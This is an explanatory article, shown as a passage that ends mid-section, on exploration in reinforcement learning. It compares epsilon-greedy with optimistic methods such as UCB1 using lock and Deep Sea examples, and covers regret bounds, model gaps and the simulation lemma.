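# Epsilon-greedy and optimistic exploration: why random action choice misses informative states, and why it often works anyway

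## What are epsilon-greedy and optimistic exploration?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward and finds itself in a new situation. It aims to collect as much reward as possible. Because it learns only from the situations its own actions lead to, it has to use some actions to gather information, which is called exploration. Epsilon-greedy and optimistic exploration are two ways to do this. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, but occasionally takes a random one. An optimistic agent treats actions and situations it has little experience of as if they were good, so it tries them.

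Epsilon-greedy is a form of undirected exploration, which relies on chance alone, while optimism is a form of directed exploration, which uses a record of what the agent has and has not yet tried. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) traces this distinction to Sebastian Thrun, who made it in 1992.

### A small task and its vocabulary

An agent faces a lock with two buttons, left and right. Twenty correct presses in a row open the lock and earn a reward of 1. One wrong press ends the attempt with no reward. The correct button depends on the position in the sequence, and the agent starts without knowing the combination.

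This twenty-step lock is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task in which each action in a state gives a reward and leads to a next state with fixed probabilities. The state is the number of correct presses so far, from 0 to 19, and the actions are the two buttons, so there are forty state-action pairs. One attempt at the lock is an episode, after which the agent returns to the start. The maximum length of an episode is the horizon, H, which is 20 here.

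A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, in each state. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write it for a policy π as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \text{average of } (r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}) \text{ when the agent takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ and then follows } \pi,$$

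where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, and the average runs over everything that chance decides.

An action's Q-value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. Suppose the agent has made seventeen correct presses and has three to go. The correct button has a Q-value of 1 if the agent will also get the last two presses right, but only 1/4 if it will choose them by coin toss.

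The agent does not start with the true Q-values, so it keeps estimates and corrects them. Q-learning, the standard method, makes this correction after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state just reached. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The bracket holds the difference between the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state and the old estimate. Take α = 0.5 and γ = 1 on the lock, with every estimate starting at zero. The first time the agent opens the lock, the estimate for the last correct press rises from 0 to 0.5. The estimate for the press before it rises only on a later visit, to 0.25, because the best estimate at the next state is then 0.5. Value spreads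 backwards through the lock one state at a time, starting only after the agent has opened it once.

Two common measures of how well an agent learns are sample complexity and regret. Sample complexity is the number of steps or episodes the agent needs to find a near-optimal policy with a stated probability, regardless of the reward it collects along the way. Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. An agent that opens the lock three times in its first hundred attempts has a regret of 97.

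### The epsilon-greedy rule

The greedy action is the one with the highest current Q-value estimate. With probability 1 − ε an epsilon-greedy agent takes it, and with probability ε it draws uniformly from all A available actions, the greedy one included. So

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/A & \text{if } a \text{ is greedy}\\ \varepsilon/A & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the greedy action 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. With ten actions, each non-greedy action gets 1%. (Papers on sample complexity often use the same letter for the accuracy they demand of the final policy. From here on, ε is always the exploration probability.)

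The rule does not specify how ε should change over time. Some practitioners hold it constant. Others start high and lower it in equal steps. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 0.95 falling to 0.05 as a typical range, or a decrease of 0.0009 per episode over a thousand episodes. The extreme schedule is explore-then-commit, where ε is 1 for a fixed period and 0 afterwards. Theorists prefer schedules that shrink as a power of time, for reasons shown in the bandit example below. In practice, Che and McInerney (2025) report in *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration*, companies running recommendation systems often choose uniform exploration because it is simple and works with any prediction model, then set its rate by habit or precedent.

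Whatever the schedule, the exploratory draw ignores what the agent is uncertain about. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call this dithering. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, is another example. It gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability, but treats an estimate based on two trials the same as one based on two million. Osband and colleagues object that dithering never rules out an action. In an exploratory draw, the agent is as likely to choose a bad action it has taken ten thousand times as one it has never tried.

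### The optimistic idea

Optimistic exploration replaces the random choice with deliberately inflated value estimates. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that acts as if the environment were as close to the best case as its past observations allow. Where the agent has plenty of experience, the best case is close to the average case, so it behaves greedily. Where experience is scarce, the best case is far above the average, and the high estimate leads the agent to try the action. If the action is as good as estimated, the agent has lost nothing by taking it. Otherwise, the new observation lowers the estimate. The agent may overestimate the same action many times, but each mistake reduces the uncertainty that caused it.

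### Both rules on a bandit

The multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, is the simplest setting for comparing the two. It is an MDP with a single state. In each of T rounds, the agent picks any one of the same A actions and receives a random reward between 0 and 1, whose mean depends only on the action.

Some exploration is necessary even with only two actions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which the first action always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A purely greedy agent tries each once, then takes whichever has the higher estimated reward. With probability 1/4, the second action gives 0 on its only trial, and the agent takes the first action from then on, getting 1/4 less reward per round on average than the second would give.

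Epsilon-greedy fixes this. With ε = 0.1, the agent eventually learns that the second action is better, but it still takes the first in at least 5% of rounds. This adds 0.0125 to its regret per round on average, or 125 after ten thousand rounds and 12,500 after a million. Under any constant ε, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

Lowering ε as T grows reduces regret, as a rough calculation shows. By round t, exploration alone has given each action about εt/A trials, so the estimates are off by roughly √(A/(εt)). Choosing greedily on these estimates adds about √(AT/ε) to the regret over all the rounds, and the exploratory draws add at most εT. Lowering ε increases the first term and decreases the second. The two balance when ε is about (A/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret of about A^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

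The optimistic counterpart is the upper confidence bound rule, UCB1. In each round the agent takes the action with the largest value of

$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where n is the number of times it has taken that action. The second term is a margin of error, and it shrinks as n grows. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves the guarantee with a short argument. With high probability every true mean lies within its margin. When the agent picks a worse action, that action's inflated value must be at least as high as the best action's inflated value, which in turn is at least the best action's true mean. So the chosen action falls short of the best by at most twice its own margin. An action that is worse by a gap Δ therefore drops out of contention after about 8 ln T/Δ² trials. Adding up the losses gives a regret of about √(AT), again up to logarithms,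 and no algorithm can improve on √(AT) in the worst case.

Suppose one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and each of the other nine does so with probability 0.4. In a million rounds, UCB1 takes each worse action about 440 times at most, while epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 takes each about 10,000 times. Over a hundred million rounds, the counts rise to about 590 at most for UCB1 and about a million for epsilon-greedy.

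The table below shows the resulting regret. For epsilon-greedy, it includes only the regret from exploratory draws, so the true regret is higher. The shrinking schedule is ε = (A ln t/t)^(1/3), capped at 1, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses. For UCB1, the table gives an upper bound of (8A/Δ) ln T + 5A, taken from Cesa-Bianchi's *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. He, Peter Auer and Paul Fischer proved this bound in 2002.

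| Rounds | ε fixed at 0.1, at least | Shrinking ε, at least | UCB1, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 450 | 1,300 | 1,520 |
| 1,000,000 | 45,000 | 33,500 | 2,260 |
| 100,000,000 | 4,500,000 | 800,000 | 3,000 |

UCB1 has a clear advantage in the long run, but over the ten thousand rounds in the first row, its guarantee is too loose to establish any. The theoretically tuned schedule explores far more than this easy problem needs because it is set for the hardest case, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) points out that its regret does not improve on easier instances. Che and McInerney also found uniform exploration competitive in the short run. In simulations with recommendation data, where the system updates only after each large batch of users and runs for a week or two in total, a well-chosen schedule could beat a batched version of Thompson sampling, a more sophisticated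 method that takes each action with the probability that it is the best one.

Epsilon-greedy can even match the logarithmic growth of UCB1 if the designer supplies the gap Δ between the best action and the runner-up. Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*, presents the schedule ε = 6A/(Δ²t), again capped at 1. In the ten-action problem, this gives 240 purely random rounds followed by a fast decline, and the exploratory draws lose only about 1,000 in reward over a million rounds. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states that the number used for Δ in a schedule of this type must be smaller than the true gap. If a cautious designer uses 0.05 instead of 0.5, the first 24,000 rounds are random and exploration loses about 51,000 in reward, which is worse than leaving ε at 0.1. UCB1 doesn't need this number, because the agent's own counts and averages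 determine when it stops trying an action.

### When the informative action is many steps away

Random exploration hurts performance on a bandit, but only to a limited extent. Every action has a probability of at least ε/A of being chosen in each round, and the agent can try any action immediately, without first taking a sequence of other actions.

In the lock, only one press gives a reward, and it is available in only one state, nineteen correct presses from the start. A random choice at the start of an episode can change the first press, but it cannot sample the twentieth. The estimates don't help the agent get there either. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) analyzes a similar lock and shows that Q-learning with all estimates starting at zero changes none of them until the agent happens to complete the whole correct sequence. A press that ends the attempt and a press that moves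 the agent one step closer both give no reward, so both keep an estimate of zero. Until the first success, the greedy action is arbitrary, and the number of episodes before that success can grow exponentially with H.

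## Why can random actions take exponentially long to reach a state?

An agent pressing at random opens the lock only if every press is right, so the chances of getting each press right multiply. Learning can make the odds even worse, as one change to the twenty-step lock shows. From here on, each correct press subtracts 0.001 from the reward, and the other rules stay the same. Opening the lock gives a total reward of 1 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.98, the highest possible for an episode, while quitting at the first press gives 0.

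### The odds of opening the lock

An agent that picks between the two buttons at random gets all twenty presses right with probability 1/2²⁰, so it opens the lock once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Half of these episodes end at the first press, and together they take about 2.1 million presses. Each extra step doubles the number of episodes, so a forty-step lock would take about a trillion.

An epsilon-greedy agent starts with the same odds, but they then get worse. Suppose it uses Q-learning with α = 0.5, γ = 1 and every estimate starting at zero. The first time it presses the correct button in the starting state, it receives a reward of −0.001, and its estimate for that button drops to −0.0005. The wrong button has only given zero reward, so its estimate stays at zero and pressing it becomes the greedy action. With ε = 0.1, the agent now presses the correct button in that state 5% of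 the time instead of 50%.

The same thing happens in each later state once the agent has pressed the correct button there. Each time, the chance of opening the lock falls tenfold, from one in a million to one in ten million, then one in a hundred million. If quitting became the greedy action in all twenty states, the chance would be 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. Technion's lecture notes *Efficient Exploration* give the general formula for a similar chain. If the agent advances only through exploratory draws, each of which succeeds with probability p, covering N steps takes (1/p)^N trials on average.

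The agent's chance of opening the lock in an episode stays above 10⁻²⁶ because it almost never reaches the later states, so it can't learn that advancing is penalized there. If it breaks ties at random, it first opens the lock after about 5.5 × 10²⁴ episodes on average. At a billion episodes per second, that is roughly 175 million years.

Epsilon-greedy leaves every sequence of actions possible, however unlikely. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, note that convergence proofs for classical reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this kind of guarantee. So the agent will eventually open the lock, but the guarantee is of little use when that takes exponentially long.

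### Why changing ε doesn't help

Wherever quitting is the greedy action, the agent presses the correct button with probability ε/2. This is at most 1/2, so epsilon-greedy can't beat random play, and it matches random play only at ε = 1, where the agent ignores its estimates. With ε = 0.5 in all twenty states, the chance of opening the lock is about one in 1.1 trillion. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, reach the same conclusion about combination locks in general. For a very long time, the greedy actions undo any progress the agent makes by exploring, so epsilon-greedy is no better than random play at any ε, and probably worse.

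A high ε also hurts an agent that already knows the combination. With ε = 0.1 it presses the correct button 95% of the time, so it gets through all twenty steps in only 36% of episodes. With ε = 0.5 this falls to 0.3%. Lowering ε over time therefore helps the agent use the combination, but it doesn't help the agent find it. If ε falls from 0.95 to 0.05 over a thousand episodes, the agent has less than a 0.1% chance of opening the lock in that time, and its odds are worse afterwards.

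Explore-then-commit can work if the random phase is long enough. The agent needs about 3.1 million random episodes for a 95% chance of opening the lock once, and more after that for the value to spread back to the start. The designer would have to know roughly how long the lock is to choose this number. A forty-step lock would need a million times as many episodes.

### What a wrong step costs

How long random actions take to reach a goal depends on how much progress a wrong action undoes, as well as on the goal's distance. Suppose an agent is in a corridor where one action moves it a step forward and the other moves it a step back, or leaves it in place if it is at the start. Choosing at random, it takes n(n + 1) steps on average to reach a goal n steps away. If the wrong action instead sends it all the way back to the start, the agent needs n correct actions in a row, which takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ −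 2 steps on average.

| Distance to the goal | Average steps if an error costs one step | Average steps if an error costs everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,097,150 |
| 50 | 2,550 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The two corridors have the same states and the same number of actions, and an agent that knows the way can walk either in n steps. Liu and Brunskill use the corridor with resets to show that random exploration can be inefficient even when there is a short route to every state. Their analysis instead uses the share of time a random walker spends in each state in the long run. In that corridor, the share halves with every step away from the start.

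Resets are not the only way to get exponential times. Whitehead (1991) studied tasks in which the agent can undo any action in one step and gets a reward only at the goal. He observed that Q-learning with zero initial estimates begins such a task as a plain random walk, and remains one until it first reaches the goal. The time this takes depends on whether a random action is more likely to move the agent towards the goal or away from it. If moving away is more likely, the time grows exponentially with the depth of the space, meaning the distance from the goal to the farthest state. If both are equally likely, it grows only in proportion to the depth for an agent that starts at a fixed distance. (In the corridor it grows as n² because the agent starts at the far end, so the starting distance grows too.)

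A slight bias away from the goal can make a random walk take far longer to reach it. Suppose the agent starts ten steps from the goal in a space a hundred steps deep, and every action changes its distance by one. If random actions are equally likely to lead toward or away from the goal, Whitehead's random walk takes 1,910 steps on average. If 51% lead away, it takes about 22,500, and at 55% it takes about 25 billion. Whitehead expected many interesting tasks to have such a bias. His example was a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random, where most of its possible actions are useless or make matters worse.

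### From random walks to general lower bounds

Whitehead's result concerns agents that start with no information and all their estimates at zero. But Koenig and Simmons proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996) that reaching a goal in a deterministic environment becomes tractable if the designer either penalises every action or changes the initial estimates. They had made a similar argument in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (1993).

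In the twenty-step lock, a penalty on each correct press made things worse because the agent could avoid it by quitting. In a task that continues until the agent reaches the goal, every action carries a penalty. If the estimates start at zero, an action the agent has tried then looks worse than one it hasn't, so the greedy agent tries something new. The penalty makes the initial zeros optimistic. In the lock, only the correct presses carry a penalty, so the same zeros make quitting look best.

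*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) uses a chain with three actions in each state. Two move the agent left, and one moves it right, towards the goal. If the horizon H is just long enough to reach the goal, only one of the 3^H possible action sequences gets there, which is one in 3.5 billion for H = 20. Giving the agent more time would not help much, because random actions move it away from the goal twice as often as towards it. This puts the chain in Whitehead's exponential class.

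Kakade studied a different family of algorithms, policy gradient methods, which estimate how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and then change the policy in the direction that increases it. Until a randomly acting agent reaches the goal, any sensible estimate of this effect is zero. That estimate is very accurate, because the true effect is tiny, but it doesn't show which way to change the policy. Any method that learns only from the agent's own random play, including Q-learning, therefore has nothing to learn from until the first success.

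Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* states a theorem about keylock MDPs, which are chains of S states with A actions each, where one action leads forward, all the others lead back to the start, and the only reward is at the end. For some keylock MDPs, with probability at least 1/2, epsilon-greedy needs on the order of A^S exploratory actions to find a near-optimal policy. With twenty states, A^S is about a million for two actions and 10²⁰ for ten. Langford also cites an algorithm that needs a number of exploratory actions roughly proportional to S × A for any MDP, and S × A is 40 for twenty states and two actions. This bound ignores logarithms and the dependence on the horizon and the required accuracy.

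### A lower bound on regret

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* gives a version of the result in terms of regret. Suppose Q-learning starts with every estimate at zero and explores with epsilon-greedy. Then there are MDPs on which its regret after T steps, counted over all episodes, is at least of order

$$\min\left(T,\; A^{H/2}\right).$$

Until T reaches about A^(H/2), the agent loses reward in proportion to the number of steps, as it would if it never learned anything.

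The proof uses a lock that takes up the first half of each episode. The agent starts in a special state, and at each of the first H/2 steps, only one of the A actions keeps it there. Any other action moves it to the remaining states, where it stays until the next episode. During the second half, the state no longer changes. If the agent is still in the special state, it can earn a reward of 1 at every step by taking the right action. All other rewards are zero, so the best policy earns H/2 per episode, and an agent that leaves the special state earns nothing.

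As in the lock without costs, an episode with such a mistake leaves every estimate at zero, so all actions are still tied when the next episode begins. If the agent breaks ties at random, epsilon-greedy chooses actions uniformly at random for any value of ε, and the agent stays in the special state for the whole first half of an episode with probability A^(−H/2).

Over K episodes, the chance of at least one success is at most K × A^(−H/2). If K is at most half of A^(H/2), the agent fails in every episode with probability at least 1/2. K failures add K × H/2 to the regret, which is T/2 because T = KH, so the expected regret is at least T/4 up to that point. Regret never decreases afterwards, which gives the bound. Averaged over all possible combinations, the chance of success is the same if the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the first button. Such a rule might fit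 one particular combination, but the agent's behaviour before its first success does not depend on the combination.

The exponent is H/2, not H, because the second half of the episode only makes success worth more. In the twenty-step lock, all H steps belong to the combination, so the wait for the first success is of order A^H.

The bound also depends on the estimates starting at zero. The same paper proves that Q-learning has regret polynomial in H when its estimates start high and it adds an exploration bonus, which is extra value for state-action pairs the agent has rarely visited.

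### Deep Sea

Researchers often test exploration methods on Deep Sea, a grid version of the lock. In Osband and colleagues' version, the agent starts in the top-left cell of an N × N grid. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right by one column, or straight down if a wall is in the way. Each episode lasts N steps. The bottom-right cell holds a chest containing either treasure, which gives a reward of 1, or a bomb, which gives a reward of −1. The agent opens the chest by choosing "right" in that cell. The contents are the same in every episode, but the agent doesn't know at first which it is.

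Each move right along the diagonal from the start to the chest gives a reward of −0.01/N, while moving left gives 0. The agent also has to learn which action moves it right in each cell, since this can vary between cells. If the chest holds treasure, the best policy is to move right at every step, which earns a total reward of 0.99.

A single move to the left puts the chest out of reach for the rest of the episode. Random play therefore opens it with probability 1/2^N per episode, as in a lock with N steps. For N = 50, opening it takes about 1.1 quadrillion episodes on average. Unlike in the lock, the episode continues after a wrong move, and the agent spends the remaining steps in cells with nothing to find.

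Osband and colleagues also use Deep Sea to show that tracking uncertainty is not enough. They consider a myopic agent, which takes an apparently bad action only if it expects to learn something useful from it right away. In the first cell, this agent soon finds out which button means "right". Pressing it again would bring a penalty and no immediate information, so the agent stops pressing it and probably never reaches the chest. To get there, it needs deep exploration, which means planning several steps ahead to reach a place where it can learn something.

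An agent that goes right wherever it knows which button does so, and guesses elsewhere, learns the correct button in at least one more cell on the diagonal each episode. It finds the best policy in at most N episodes and in (N + 1)/2 on average, or 25.5 for N = 50.

### Softmax and Gaussian noise

Softmax exploration chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/η), where the temperature η controls how random the choice is. It is less harmful than epsilon-greedy in the twenty-step lock because its probabilities depend on how far apart the estimates are. The agent estimates advancing at about −0.001 and quitting at 0, so with η = 0.1 it presses the correct button 49.75% of the time. Even if this held in all twenty states, it would open the lock only once in about 1.16 million episodes.

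Softmax can't do better than random play here either. As long as quitting has the higher estimated value, softmax picks the correct button with probability below 1/2 at any temperature, and lowering the temperature reduces that probability further. Osband and colleagues find that softmax and epsilon-greedy both need on the order of 2^N episodes in Deep Sea.

When actions are continuous, such as the force a motor applies, agents often explore by adding independent Gaussian noise to each action. In a continuous version of the lock, the agent must turn a dial to the correct side of zero at each step. If its policy sets the dial to zero, the noise moves it to the correct side half the time, so the chance of twenty correct turns is again 1/2²⁰. If the policy sets the dial on the wrong side by 1.645 standard deviations of the noise, the chance of a correct turn is 5%, and the chance of twenty is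 0.05²⁰.

In all these methods, the random part of one action is independent of the random part of the next, so the agent doesn't follow through on an exploratory step, and successive deviations often cancel out. After a hundred independent pushes of equal size, each equally likely to go left or right, an object is typically only about ten push-lengths from where it started. Dabney and colleagues show the same effect in an open grid where the greedy policy walks straight down from the top. With ε at 0.5 or below, the agent is very unlikely to leave a narrow band around the greedy path. Even when it acts entirely at random, it takes many steps to visit the bottom corners.

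### Repeating the random action

Under epsilon-greedy, every sequence of k exploratory actions has the same probability, (ε/A)^k. Dabney and colleagues point out that changing ε raises or lowers the probability of all these sequences equally. Their temporally extended epsilon-greedy instead favours sequences that repeat the same action. With probability ε, the agent picks a random action and repeats it for a random number of steps, n. The probability of n is proportional to 1/n², so most runs are short but a few are very long.

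They chose this distribution after trying several on a chain task. When the runs were too short, the agent kept switching direction and almost never reached the larger rewards. When very long runs were too common, it spent all its time exploring. Some animals appear to search for food similarly, picking a random direction and following it for a distance that is usually short but occasionally very long.

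Suppose all twenty correct presses in the lock use the same button. With ε = 0.1, the agent starts an exploratory run of repeated presses at the first step 10% of the time. Half of these runs use the correct button, and about 3% last at least twenty steps, so the agent opens the lock about once in 640 episodes, even if quitting is the greedy action in every state. But if the correct button alternates, nearly every exploratory run has to be exactly one press long. The agent is then more than ten thousand times less likely to open the lock than with ordinary epsilon-greedy, which succeeds with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁶ per episode.

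The method therefore relies on an action having much the same effect from one state to the next, which is often true when the actions are directions of movement. Dabney and colleagues found that it clearly beat epsilon-greedy on a 23 × 23 grid, on two control problems with rare rewards, and on Deep Sea. When they added it to R2D2, a deep reinforcement learning agent, the median score across 57 Atari games rose from 16.44 to 17.77 times the human level, and a measure of how far the agent fell short of humans dropped from 0.102 to 0.077. The improvement came mainly from games where exploration is hard, with little or no loss on the others.

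The Deep Sea result in Dabney and colleagues' main comparison comes from a version where each action moves the agent in the same direction in every cell. When the direction varies from cell to cell, as in Osband and colleagues' definition, Dabney and colleagues expect their method to do considerably worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy. They expect the same in grids full of mines that end the episode and in mazes that turn every few steps. Long runs of one action can also waste time where there is no danger, for example when the agent walks into a wall for thousands of steps.

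## How do missing state-action pairs spoil the agent's plan?

An agent that rarely reaches a distant state has little or no data on what its actions do there. It still has to estimate the value of those actions, because the value of each earlier action depends on what can follow it. A wrong estimate near the end of a task can therefore change what the agent does at the start.

### From data to a plan

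Belomestny and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from experience. A model-free agent, such as one that uses Q-learning, updates its Q-values directly after each step. A model-based agent first estimates the MDP, then plans as if the estimate were correct.

The model-based agent estimates transitions by counting. If it has taken action a in state s a total of N(s,a) times, and N(s,a,s′) of those led to s′, its estimates are

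$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)},\qquad \hat r(s,a)=\text{average reward observed after taking } a \text{ in } s.$$

It then runs value iteration, which applies the following update to every state-action pair, over and over, until the numbers settle:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow \hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Each round carries value one step back from later states to earlier ones.

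If the agent has never tried a pair, the first fraction is 0/0, so the designer has to choose a value. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) make every next state equally likely, only so that the probabilities add up to one. In their bandit example, they give an untried action an average reward of 0. Q-learning also has no data for an untried pair, so the pair keeps its initial estimate, usually zero.

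### A plan with one pair missing

An example task has four states in a row. In each state the agent can stop or go on. Stopping ends the episode and gives a reward of 4 in state 1, 3 in state 2, 2 in state 3 and 1 in state 4. Going on from states 1, 2 and 3 gives no reward and moves the agent to the next state. Going on from state 4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

The agent has tried seven of the eight state-action pairs a hundred times each, and its model of them is exact. It has never tried going on in state 4, and the designer has set that pair's value to 0.

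| State | Value of stopping | True value of going on | Agent's estimate for going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 (never tried) |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

Value iteration fills in the last column from the top. In state 4, stopping looks better than going on, so the state seems to be worth 1. Going on from state 3 is then worth 1, less than the 2 for stopping there, and so on back to state 1. The single missing pair makes the greedy action wrong in all four states, so the agent plans to stop immediately and collect 4, when the best policy collects 10.

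More computation doesn't help, because value iteration has already solved the wrong model exactly. More data from this plan doesn't help either. In a million episodes, the agent would stop in state 1 every time and receive 4, as predicted, and its count for the missing pair would stay at 0. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would go on in all four states about once in 160,000 episodes. After one such episode, a planning agent's next run of value iteration would put 10 in every row. A Q-learning agent would need several more visits to carry the value back to state 1.

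An agent can have a reason for choosing the zero. Osband and colleagues describe an agent in Deep Sea that fills the gaps in its model with the average outcome it expects. It considers treasure and a bomb equally likely, so the chest has an expected reward of 0, and every step towards it incurs a penalty. The agent therefore plans to stay away and never learns what the chest holds. The average doesn't account for the agent's ability to look once, then come back for treasure or avoid a bomb.

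### Why underestimates survive

Suppose the designer had filled in 10 for the missing pair and the true reward was 0. The agent would go on to state 4, receive 0 instead of 4, and correct its model. That mistake costs 4, once. The underestimate in the example costs 6 in every episode for as long as the agent follows its plan. (R-MAX, an optimistic algorithm, uses the highest possible value for unknown pairs for this reason.)

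*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes the same asymmetry, in which exploitation corrects overestimates but correcting underestimates takes exploration. Some underestimates do no harm. If going on in state 4 really yielded 3, the estimate of zero would be wrong, but stopping in state 1 would still be the best policy. An underestimated action that still has the highest estimate also gets corrected, because the agent keeps taking it. Underestimates do lasting damage when they put the best action's estimate below another action's.

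Chen, Chi and colleagues analyse Q-learning with fresh data on every state-action pair in every round, so no pair can stay untried. In that setting, they seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that overestimation is the bigger problem. Q-learning takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which favours those that happen to be too high. Their bound on the resulting overestimates is larger than their bound on underestimates by a factor of 1/√(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.99.

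Overestimates are also dangerous when the agent has a fixed dataset and can't collect more. In an example from the same book, one action has a mean reward of 1 and another a mean of 0, both with noise of variance 1. The dataset contains one trial of the worse action, and the rest are of the better one. Choosing the action with the higher average then picks the worse one at least 7.5% of the time, however large the dataset is. An agent that could keep acting would try the worse action again and find the mistake. For fixed datasets, the book recommends subtracting a margin of error from each average, whereas UCB1 adds one. A low value for an untried pair is thus a sensible precaution when the agent can't collect more data, but it can keep an agent that is still exploring from trying the pair.

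### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Q-learning's estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. This holds regardless of the initial estimates or how good the policy that collects the data is.

A greedy agent in the four-state task doesn't meet the first condition. An agent with a constant ε meets it if it can reach every state, but one that lowers ε too quickly may not. Suppose the estimates favour quitting in every state of the twenty-step lock, and ε falls as t^(−1/3) with the episode number t, the rate that works for a bandit. The chance of opening the lock in episode t is then (ε/2)²⁰. Over infinitely many episodes, these chances add up to only about one in a million.

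The theorem also gives no time limit. Chen, Chi and colleagues present a version with a time limit for data from a fixed policy. The number of steps it requires is proportional to 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the share of steps that the policy spends on its least-visited pair. In the twenty-step lock, 1/μ_min would be 40 if an agent could divide its time equally among the forty pairs, but it is about 2.1 million under random play.

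### The simulation lemma

Some gaps in a model matter more than others. The simulation lemma makes this precise by bounding how far a policy's value in an estimated model can be from its value in the real environment. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 to study exploration, according to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024).

The original version uses the model's largest error anywhere. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model has them right, and it misplaces at most a fraction p of the next-state probability in every state. The value error is then at most γp/(1 − γ)². With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. It is so loose because it keeps adding new errors after the model's prediction has already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr remove this double counting and get about 83, which is the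 best possible bound. But one missing state-action pair can make p equal to 1, which raises even their bound to 99, almost the maximum value of 100.

A more useful version weights each error by how often the policy runs into it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives it by adding up one-step errors along a trajectory in the real environment. For a task that always ends, without discounting, the sum is

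$$\hat V^{\pi}-V^{\pi}=\sum_{s,a}w^{\pi}(s,a)\Big[\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\big(\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Here V^π is the average total reward of policy π from the start, V̂^π is the model's estimate of it, and V̂^π(s′) is the estimate from state s′ onwards. The weight w^π(s,a) is the average number of times per episode that the policy takes action a in state s. The bracketed term is the model's error at that pair. If all values lie between 0 and V_max, the size of this error is at most the reward error plus V_max times the share of next-state probability that the model misplaces.

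In the four-state task, the bracket is −10 at the missing pair and 0 everywhere else. Stopping immediately never visits that pair, so the model gives this policy its correct value of 4. Always going on visits the pair once per episode, so the model gives that policy a value of 0 instead of 10. The agent's predictions about its own behaviour are perfect, so checking them against experience would never reveal the problem.

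Lobel and Parr also bound the reward an agent loses by planning in the wrong model. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one that looks best in the model, then

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\big(V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big)+\big(\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big).$$

The first bracket is how much the model undervalues the best policy, and the second is how much it overvalues the agent's plan. Following the plan produces data on the pairs that determine the second bracket, so that error shrinks, but the first can stay as large as it was. In the example, the brackets are 10 and 0, and the actual loss is 6.

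### The coverage ratio

The estimates for a pair tried n times are typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. To value a good policy accurately, the agent therefore needs enough data at the pairs that policy visits. The coverage ratio, which the literature calls single-policy concentrability, measures how far the data fall short:

$$C^*=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^{\,b}(s,a)}.$$

In an episodic task, d* is the probability that the best policy visits the pair at a given step of the episode, and d^b is the same probability for the policy that collected the data. The smallest possible ratio is 1, reached when the data match the best policy's visits. Pairs that the best policy never visits don't count, so recordings of an expert opening the lock have a ratio of 1 even if they contain no wrong presses.

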